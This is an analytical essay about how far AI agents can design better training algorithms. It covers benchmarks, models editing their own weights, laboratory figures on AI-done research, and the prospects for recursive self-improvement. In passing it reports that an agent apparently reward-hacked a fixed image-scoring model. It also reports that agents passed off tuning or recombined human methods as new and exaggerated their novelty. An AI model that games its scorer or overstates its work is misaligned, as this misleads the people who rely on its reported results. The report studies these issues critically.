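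Some improvements from these small tasks do carry over to larger models. Muon spread from the speedrun to Kimi K2, and Karpathy's 20 changes still worked on a model with twice as many layers. Speedrunners' methods brought only slightly smaller gains on a model with 1.5 billion parameters than on one with 124 million, according to *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. Karpathy expects laboratories to have swarms of agents tune small models and then test the best ideas at ever larger scales. Kahn reports that Karpathy told his followers this is "just engineering" but conceded that it gets much more complex with a large laboratory's code.

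A fixed target also rewards changes that are useless elsewhere. Stopping as soon as the loss reaches 3.28 saves time in the speedrun, but someone training a model for use has no reason to stop there. As the runs get shorter, start-up and data loading take up a larger share of the time, so contestants gain more from improving them. Five-minute experiments are similarly biased towards whatever learns fastest at the start, so a smaller model or a higher learning rate can come out ahead even if it would do worse in a five-hour run.

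The best values for many hyperparameters also change with model size. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of its improvements probably won't scale to larger models. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Muon's advantage shrank as models grew.

The opposite error, rejecting a change whose benefit grows with scale, may do more harm. Such a change can look worthless in a small model, so an agent that keeps only immediate improvements will discard it. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the past gain in efficiency to changes of this kind, above all the Transformer, but Gundlach found none among the speedrun's records that clearly qualified. Testing each idea at several model sizes would help show whether the saving grows or shrinks with scale. The nanochat leaderboard partly addresses the problem by accepting only changes that should work across model depths. But an agent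 that had to train three or four models per idea could test far fewer ideas on the same budget.

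## Can AI agents redesign a training algorithm they are given?

Agents that could change anything in a small pretraining script mostly tuned it, but each run lasted only five minutes, which gave a new learning rule little chance to show a benefit. In AI4AI-Bench, agents get runs of up to 12 hours and explicit instructions to improve the training algorithm. On average, they improved only slightly on the code they received, and the best-documented gains came from extra training and new training signals rather than new learning rules.

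### Four hours to edit, twelve hours to train

The benchmark by Chi and colleagues uses ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training procedure and a fixed starting model. Seven of them work on language models, though none involves pretraining one. An agent gets four hours on one B300, a recent Nvidia processor. During that time it can rewrite any of the code, train trial models and check them with a quick test any number of times, but it can't run the final test. Only its edited code is kept. The benchmark runs this code from the beginning on a fresh machine for up to 12 hours, scores the last three saved versions of the model and uses the best score. It runs and scores the repository's original code in the same way.

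The code has to work from a clean start, so an agent can't succeed by submitting a model it trained during the four hours. In some tasks, however, the quick test and the final test overlap. In one task, the agent can tune its method on 2,000 of the 10,000 images later used to score it.

The ten final tests measure different things, so Chi and colleagues put them on one scale. A result that only matches the original code scores 0.1 and a perfect one scores 1. A result x that beats the original code's result b scores

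σ = 0.1 + 0.9 · (φ(x) − φ(b))/(φ(x*) − φ(b))

where x* is the perfect result and φ converts the test's units into a quantity that rises steadily with quality. Worse results get between 0 and 0.1, and attempts that produce no usable model get 0.

One task is to prune a language model by removing 70% of its weights while keeping its perplexity low. The original code gives a perplexity of 53.4, and the best submissions reduced it to 13.0. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so φ here is minus the loss. The loss fell from 3.98 to 2.56, closing 1.42/3.98, or 36%, of the distance to a perfect predictor's loss of 0. This gives a score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.42. Measured in raw perplexity, the same result would seem to close 77% of the distance.

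### Most of the gain comes from two tasks

Chi and colleagues tested six models, most of them at five or six levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The mean score was 0.166, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. The original code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1, so these averages are about 7% and 17% of the way from the original code to a perfect result. These percentages are approximate because results below the baseline are scored on a different scale. Of the 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the original code, including 19 that produced no usable model.

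Spending doesn't explain the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 0.191 at a median cost of $434. Kimi K3 came third with 0.174, and its attempts at all ten tasks cost $30.

The table shows the best of the 29 attempts at each task and the average score of all of them:

| Task | Final test | Original code | Best result | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Programming problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
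| Reinforcement learning on Sokoban | Boards solved | 17.0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| On-policy distillation | Competition mathematics | 43.6% | 44.9% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Reward model | Better answer recognized | 74.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Preference optimization | Prompts with instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Reinforcement learning for images | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
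| Making a model forget facts | Balance of forgetting and usefulness | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Generating molecules | Loss (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Averaging 72 image models | Images recognized | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Pruning | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Sokoban and pruning together account for about 70% of the net gain over the original code. The average score on the other eight tasks is 0.12, or about 3% of the distance. The average attempt was no better than the original code on four tasks, three of which are common stages of language-model post-training.

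The image result probably overstates what the agent achieved. The same fixed scoring model supplies both the training reward and the final score, so an agent can raise its score by producing pictures that the scoring model rates highly but people would not. Such models are usually trained on human ratings between 1 and 10, so a score of 17.7 looks more like reward hacking than a real improvement in the pictures. The preference-optimization result is more convincing because it comes from a separate test of whether a model follows explicit instructions. Chi and colleagues don't describe that solution in detail, so the cause of the result is unclear.

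### Longer runs and new losses

Chi and colleagues had a separate language model read the agents' edits in 280 submissions, excluding Kimi K3's. It found changes it could classify in 263. Of these, 141 changed only how long the model trained, how often the program saved it, which saved version to keep, the hyperparameters, or how many weights the program could adjust. The other 122 also changed the loss, the update rule, the data, or the source of supervision (the signal for what is right).

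The 122 submissions that changed how the model learns scored 0.226 on average, and the rest scored 0.126. Chi and colleagues conclude that algorithm design is where agents can make progress, but that most never attempt it. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed how the model learns from 8% to 64%, while the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

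They read this as effort making agents bolder rather than better at each attempt. But among the OpenAI models, the only ones with the lowest setting, the median number of evaluations per configuration also rose with effort, from 4 to 16, and the median number of edited lines rose from 18 to 246. Agents also became more reliable. Six of the 30 attempts at the lowest level produced no usable model. If those six had matched the original code, the average at that level would have been 0.114, so about a fifth of the gain from effort came from submitting a usable model more often. No single model improved at every step up in effort. Claude Opus 5 did best at medium effort, scoring 0.288, compared with 0.225 at the maximum.

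### Pruning, averaging and pushing boxes

The original pruning code estimates which weights matter least, removes them in one pass and stops. One agent replaced this with three stages. It used a different rule to choose and adjust the surviving weights, trained each layer to imitate the corresponding layer of the unpruned model, and then trained the whole pruned model to imitate the unpruned one for 666 steps. Its first attempt produced a model with a perplexity of 572. The agent traced this to a bug that overwrote the first layer's input, so the pruning step used data from the last layer. After the fix, perplexity fell to about 13.

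This is good engineering, but it combines familiar kinds of method, and much of the gain may come from training a model that the original code never trains. The comparison is also slightly less even than Chi and colleagues suggest. They describe the original code as having the same budget, but it only has the same time limit and doesn't necessarily use all of it. The original Sokoban program, for instance, finishes in 46 minutes, while agents are instructed to make good use of the 12 hours. About 96% of the classified submissions changed how long the model trains or how often the program saves it. When a longer run produces a better model, part of the gain comes from the extra compute.

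In the averaging task, the original code takes the plain average of the weights of 72 image-recognition models. One agent first made testing faster by packing the weights into a single matrix in the processor's memory, which cut the time to evaluate a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38. It could then compare several methods on the 2,000 available images. The plain average recognized 68.8% of them and the best single model 69.4%. Adding models one at a time and keeping those that helped gave 70.3%, and learning the proportions by gradient descent gave 70.2%. Both of the better methods were already established, so the agent's contribution was the faster test.

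The original Sokoban program trains the model by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Five submissions reached a perfect score, and a sixth solved 511 of the 512 boards. The five perfect submissions dropped reinforcement learning, at least at first. They generated many boards, used a solver program to find the best move in each position, and trained the model to imitate those moves. One also let the model play and added the solver's correct move for every position it reached to the training data, including those it reached only through its own mistakes.

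It took some judgement to see that reinforcement learning was the wrong tool here. But imitation training is an old algorithm, and it worked because of the labelled moves. A developer could save those moves in a file and give them to any ordinary fine-tuning program, so by the usual standard the solution is mostly data. The method also works only where a solver exists, so it would not help a laboratory train a model to solve problems that nobody has yet written a program for.

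### Does changing the algorithm pay off?

This weakens the argument from the two averages, 0.226 and 0.126, because solver-labelled moves count there as a change to how the model learns. Sokoban is also almost the only task where a perfect score is possible. A model with 1.5 billion parameters won't solve every competition problem, and no model predicts text perfectly. If the unavoidable loss on the pruning task's text were 1.82, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula, an ideal language model would score only 0.59. One perfect Sokoban result therefore raises an average far more than an excellent result on another task can.

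Chi and colleagues repeated the comparison without Sokoban. Submissions that changed learning then averaged 0.182 and the rest averaged 0.128, so the gap shrank from 0.100 to 0.054. This comparison still doesn't account for differences among the other nine tasks. Pruning alone raises the average of whichever group has more pruning submissions. Comparing submissions within each task would avoid this problem.

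They acknowledge that the comparison isn't randomized and that stronger models change the learning method more often. Stronger models may simply do everything better, although the gap had the same direction within four of the five models. A language model sorted the submissions, which adds uncertainty because a submission that changes a loss usually also changes hyperparameters and training length. A better experiment would test a successful submission's new loss, new data and longer training separately. Without that experiment, it is unclear whether better algorithms are the reason ambitious submissions tend to score higher.

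The unreachable targets also make the 7% figure understate the agents' ability, since nobody could have closed much of the remaining gap. The 124 attempts that scored below the original code are better evidence of weakness, because that comparison doesn't depend on the targets. But some of those attempts fell only slightly short. In supervised fine-tuning, many scored between 12.4% and 12.7%, and with 175 test problems a difference that small could be noise.

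### Against the best human methods

An agent can beat a repository's original code without beating the best published method. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) sets this higher standard. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas of machine learning, from language models and optimizers to robotics and weather forecasting. In each task, an agent must improve one component, such as a loss or a part of the architecture, and can edit only that component's code. It sees complete implementations of at least three strong human-designed methods.

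Several rules are meant to stop agents from raising their scores by other means. Hyperparameters that all methods share, such as batch size and number of passes, must stay within protected ranges, and a cap on the number of parameters keeps agents from building a bigger model. When Lyu and colleagues removed the cap, some submissions beat the best human method by building a bigger model. Each new method also has to work in at least three settings, which may be different datasets or model sizes. The score is a geometric mean over these settings, so a failure in one lowers it sharply. On each measure, the worst human method gets 0 and the best gets 50.

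An agent could take at most 20 actions, of which three could be tests, and had no web search. The models are older than those in AI4AI-Bench:

| | First test, all areas | Final result, all areas | Language models | Optimization and theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human method | – | 42.6 | 43.7 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
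| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 34.7 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 41.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 38.1 | 29.9 |

The last two columns also give final results. The human average is below 50 because different human methods win on different measures. No agent reached it overall, even though each could have submitted a human method it had been shown. Lyu and colleagues stress this failure, but the overall average hides stronger results in some areas. Three of the five agents beat the best human methods in optimization and theory, which covers optimizers, hyperparameter search and other topics, and Gemini matched them on language models. These results don't show that agents can invent better optimizers, because each area has only 13 to 18 tasks and agents had a slight advantage from being able to pick the best of three tests.

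Lyu and colleagues also conclude that agents find tuning easier than invention. They gave agents the same tasks with two different instructions, one asking for a new scientific method and the other for the best result through engineering. The three weaker models did better with the engineering instruction, especially after several rounds. Opus 4.6 and Gemini did about equally well with both, so the finding applies only to the weaker models. Even for them, the comparison is imprecise, because an agent asked to invent can tune instead and call the result a new method. Experts who read the submissions found that DeepSeek and Qwen mostly did this.

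The same experts found that agents usually combined parts of the human methods they had seen and presented the combination as new. New mechanisms were rare, and the agents seldom explained why they should work. GPT-5.4 tried the most unusual designs but tended to exaggerate their novelty, while Opus 4.6 mostly relied on careful tuning. Access to the web, or to detailed derivations from the original papers, generally helped only a little.

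Agents that had to plan their own experiments usually did worse. In five pretraining tasks, the standard procedure allowed three full runs of a 345-million-parameter model. Lyu and colleagues let agents divide the compute of the first two runs among models of 51 to 345 million parameters, with up to 20 tests. Human researchers use tests at different sizes to find out whether an idea holds up at larger scale, so this option should have helped. But only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget. Opus 4.6 used much more and ended with a lower score. A loop that depends on finding changes whose benefit grows with scale would especially need the ability to plan such experiments.

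Lyu and colleagues found a related problem with automated search when they hid one of a task's three settings from it. They tried OpenEvolve, which also produced the optimizer RS-MR, and separately tried updating a language model's weights based on the results of its experiments. With both methods, results on the two visible settings held steady or improved, while results on the hidden one got worse.

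### Changing the weights without training

In November 2026, two teams had models edit weights directly instead of using a training algorithm. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, interpreted the earlier result as a sign that frontier models will edit their own weights and begin an era of recursive self-improvement without human involvement.

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra studied the model's answers to practice problems, traced the repetition to a direction in two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of them. According to the Russian news article *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the score on 500 mathematics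 problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit seems to have let Qwen use mathematical ability it already had. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that the successful session took about 20 hours. Astra couldn't significantly improve a small Google model that rarely repeated itself, because ordinary algebra mistakes have no single cause that an edit could remove.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint led from the University of Illinois, had a model edit itself. Qwen3.5-27B received its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace that blocked gradients and optimizers. It could run itself up to 20 times per session. In one session, it compared its internal state on 20 answers that finished with its state on 20 that didn't, and took the direction u from the average of the first group to the average of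 the second. It then changed two matrices in layer 8 according to

W_new = W − 0.05 · u·uᵀ·W

which makes each matrix write 5% less along that direction. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

In a later series of eight sessions, an outside program tested each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. The two best edits raised accuracy by 4.0 and 6.6 points. The larger gain came from adding 0.5 to one set of control values in every linear-attention layer, a type of layer that keeps a running summary of the text. This is closer to adjusting a setting than to redesigning an algorithm, and a simple search over a few such values might have found it. The edit again helped the model finish its answers. On one problem, the unedited model repeated the same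 sentence 549 times and never answered.

Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use only rises over eight sessions. Their graph shows this, but every session started from the original weights, so later edits replaced earlier ones instead of adding to them. They also claim that the ability emerges with scale, because the 2-billion-parameter model made no edit and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models broke themselves by adding random noise. The evidence for this claim comes from very few sessions with one family of models.

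Their repair experiment is more impressive as diagnosis. They used strong noise to overwrite eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, and the copy then solved none of the test problems. The session's tools gave the undamaged model only the copy's weights. Nothing blocked its access to the original weight files, but its code never opened them. The model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, but it also made unnecessary and harmful changes to 19 other matrices. The repaired copy reached 33.0% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the original. Applying only the change to the faulty matrix would have restored accuracy to 55.0%.

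None of these edits gives the next training run a better rule, because both teams changed only the weights, θ, and left the loss, the update rule and the data alone. A successor that starts from new random weights would not benefit from such an edit. Developers couldn't copy the edit over either, because u describes layer 8 of one model, and another model's layer 8 will represent things differently. A successor that continued training from the edited weights would inherit the improvement once, though further training might undo it. Developers could also use the diagnosis, for example by penalizing repetition during reinforcement learning, but that would change the loss.

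Developers could run an editing session on every new model after training, just as they can reuse a data filter. Fan and colleagues describe the model as "its own optimizer", but so far people have designed the sessions, and the model's edits don't improve them. The process would become recursive if an edited model made better edits than its predecessor. The Illinois team could not observe this because none of its sessions began with an edited model.

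## How much algorithm work do AI systems do inside the laboratories?

Laboratories have stronger models and far more computing power than the teams behind most public experiments, so their agents may do more than outsiders have seen. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems, and an outside team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. AI systems now write most of Anthropic's code, and the company's models seem to be improving faster than before. But none of these figures measures how much of the improvement came from better training algorithms, let alone from algorithms an AI system devised.

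### Lines of code

According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The count covers only production lines that Anthropic could trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code generated by other programs. Anthropic's leaders have also mentioned 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

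These percentages measure general coding. The whole update rule of the Lion optimizer fits into three lines, so a new training algorithm would barely change a count of lines, while a large clean-up of old software could change it a lot.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code is for work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years.

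Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the eightfold figure means for researchers' productivity, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. In the simplest case, described by a reader of his post, every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and researchers used to spend half their time on each. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could only double the time they spend on other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that coding used to take at least seven eighths of their time or that they now write more code for each idea.

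The second possibility seems more likely, and in that case research grows more slowly than code. Under one common assumption in economics, research output would be proportional to the square root of coding multiplied by the square root of other work. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work would then produce about 2.8 times (√8) as much research. Even this may be too high, because it leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

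### Making the same training faster

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test: make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude can repeatedly rewrite, run and time the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

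A program that learned differently would presumably fail the checks, so this is a test of systems engineering. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real training speed-up, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Opus 4.8 saved only about 1.5% on the NanoGPT speedrun script, which was already heavily optimized.

Google DeepMind has reported that an automated search sped up real training runs. Its AlphaEvolve system, presented in May 2025, has Gemini models rewrite programs and uses automatic tests to score the results. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that part of Gemini's training 23% faster and cut the total training time by 1%, which implies that the calculation had taken up only about a twentieth of the total. Gemini did help to train its own successors, but this too was systems engineering, and the compute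 multiplier was only about 1.01.

### Who has the ideas?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas are worth pursuing and decide what to scale up. Such a system could implement and test a new training algorithm without having come up with it.

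OpenAI's other figures mostly measure activity. In mid-August, agents in its research organization worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using over $600 worth of tokens a day at OpenAI's public prices. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, when tracking began. OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

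A breakdown of what the agents wrote is more informative. OpenAI sorted their tokens into six phases of research, using a scheme from Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the tokens went into code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Tokens are a poor measure of ideas. Proposing a new loss function takes one sentence and testing it takes perhaps thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share even if agents did all of it. Still, the breakdown is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people choose the research directions.

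Longer tasks also need human help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That share doesn't count failed tasks, so agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks on their own. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Anthropic tested research judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher's choice of direction had led the work off course. Claude models received only the record of the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to the session's outcome, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

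Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision could have been better, which favours the models. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the models would make the better suggestion in roughly 40% of cases. That is impressive for a system that sees only part of the background. But many of the sessions dealt with problems such as a training run that kept crashing, and being able to diagnose a crash may be weak evidence of being able to invent a loss function.

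One experiment came closer to algorithm design. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran tests and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the weak supervisor's own score and the ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for instance, the people's method would score about 65% and the agents' about 79%.

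The agents worked for 800 hours, around ten times as many as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A method for this problem could change the data, by correcting or discarding the weak model's doubtful answers, or change the algorithm, by altering how the loss treats those answers. Anthropic's essay doesn't name the agents' best methods, so it is unclear which kind they were.

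Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even if it never learned to choose good research problems. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Claude already does this kind of work well, but missing the next change as important as the Transformer could be a major setback.

### When Claude "leads"

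In September 2026, Anthropic started publishing an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs, which it presents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where it "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

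By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. To reach AL5, a system would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

The level does not depend on who had the idea. A researcher might think of a new update rule and ask Claude to implement, tune and test it at three model sizes. Another might ask Claude to find any change that makes training more efficient. Claude would lead in both cases, but it would have chosen the algorithm only in the second. The 26% total also combines research with engineering, so it could rise quickly through infrastructure work alone.

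AI's share of the work can also rise without AI replacing anyone. Suppose a team does 100 units of work led by people, and Claude then takes on 35 units of maintenance that nobody had found time for. If the index counts every unit equally, Claude now leads 35 out of 135, or 26%, while the people do as much as before. Anthropic has reported work of this kind, such as the 800 fixes in April, but has not said how much of the increase it accounts for.

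The measurement is also uncertain. Anthropic based it on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be unreliable judges of AI-generated work. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the rating, but small differences between this index and another laboratory's would mean little.

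### Is progress speeding up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether models are improving faster, which shares of work don't show. Between August 12 and October 29, METR's researchers studied internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

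The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Other estimates of the change in pace vary considerably:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
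| METR, with other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 times |

METR's main figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. With the unreleased models included, the results no longer fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, although the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern.

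The factor of two could still be misleading. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant despite the wide range of estimates. Some acceleration seems likely, since even the lowest estimate is above 1, but a doubling is much less certain.

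METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, the cause must be better algorithms, data or engineering, and progress in these may have more than doubled in speed. For example, if growing compute had supplied half of the earlier progress and continued at the same rate, progress from everything else would have to be 2.8 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

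METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the increase and everything else for about 0.2. But an assistant that halves the time it takes to build a data filter counts toward this figure in the same way as one that helps design an optimizer, so the estimate gives little indication of which part of training the research improved.

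METR's researchers saw data that might help to separate the parts of the acceleration. According to thezvi, Anthropic showed them its past gains in algorithmic efficiency for pretraining and reinforcement learning, along with improvements in data efficiency, processor use and the cost of running models. METR's published key findings don't break down the acceleration by these factors. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

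Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, and it suggests that some of the withheld methods would work elsewhere. But the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement on the question that matters most here.

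### Twelve times as productive?

Employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In informal Slack polls in October, users of its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

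METR regards the October answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a February risk report. It objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Even an accurate answer of 12 would be compatible with a company that moves only twice as fast. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

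1/((1 − f) + f/12)

which equals 2 when f is about 0.55. The remaining 45% of the original work would then take up about nine tenths of the time. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic itself applies to its organization. After Claude began producing so much code, human review became a bottleneck. In algorithm research, the slow part could be waiting for a large training run to show whether an idea works, which faster coding does nothing to shorten.

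METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

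So far AI has sped up Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant. Staff told METR that fully autonomous work by AI matters less, although there are signs that such work will soon matter more. McCandlish summarizes METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

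## Would better training algorithms compound from one generation to the next?

AI systems could make important contributions to model training without each generation improving faster than the last. Chi and colleagues argue that most of any compounding would have to come from the training algorithm, because systems engineering and data run into limits. Faster code stops helping once it makes full use of the hardware. Human text is finite, generated text largely restates what its generator already knows, and each further halving of the avoidable loss takes several times as many tokens as the one before. But a better objective or update rule, they write, gets more capability out of the same compute in every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent. Their examples include Adam, GRPO and DPO (a common loss for preference optimization). Developers have benefited from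 each of these ever since it was invented.

### A higher level or faster growth

Much of this is true of data work too. Developers can run a good filter on every new crawl of the web, and they can use a program that writes and checks practice problems to help train one model after another. Improving algorithms also has the same diminishing returns as adding text, because each halving of the avoidable loss would require a compute multiplier of nearly 50.

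An update rule can't run out of raw material, but a gain that lasts is not the same as a gain that compounds. Suppose compute grows fourfold from each generation of models to the next, and an agent finds an optimizer with a multiplier of 3 just before the second generation:

| Effective compute | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new optimizer | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
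| With the new optimizer | 1 | 12 | 48 | 192 |

The better optimizer makes every later generation three times better off, but it is a one-time gain. From the second generation on, growth is fourfold per generation with or without it. Growth speeds up only if the better successor finds the next improvement sooner than its predecessor would have, or finds a bigger one. That depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

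### How long the next doubling takes

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI systems took over all research on AI software while the stock of chips stayed the same. They start with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress slows.

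If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. That can't happen, so some limit outside the model would have to stop it.

The general version needs only one number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. For efficiency to double once, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. Meanwhile, research effort has doubled, because the same chips now do twice as much. The time a doubling takes, compared with the one before, is therefore

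2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. If the first takes a month, the first six take about 4.6 months and the seventh takes half a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first again takes a month, the first five take about ten months and the sixth takes more than four. Even with this slowdown, AI software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to today's yearly progress from software and hardware together.

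### Are the returns high enough?

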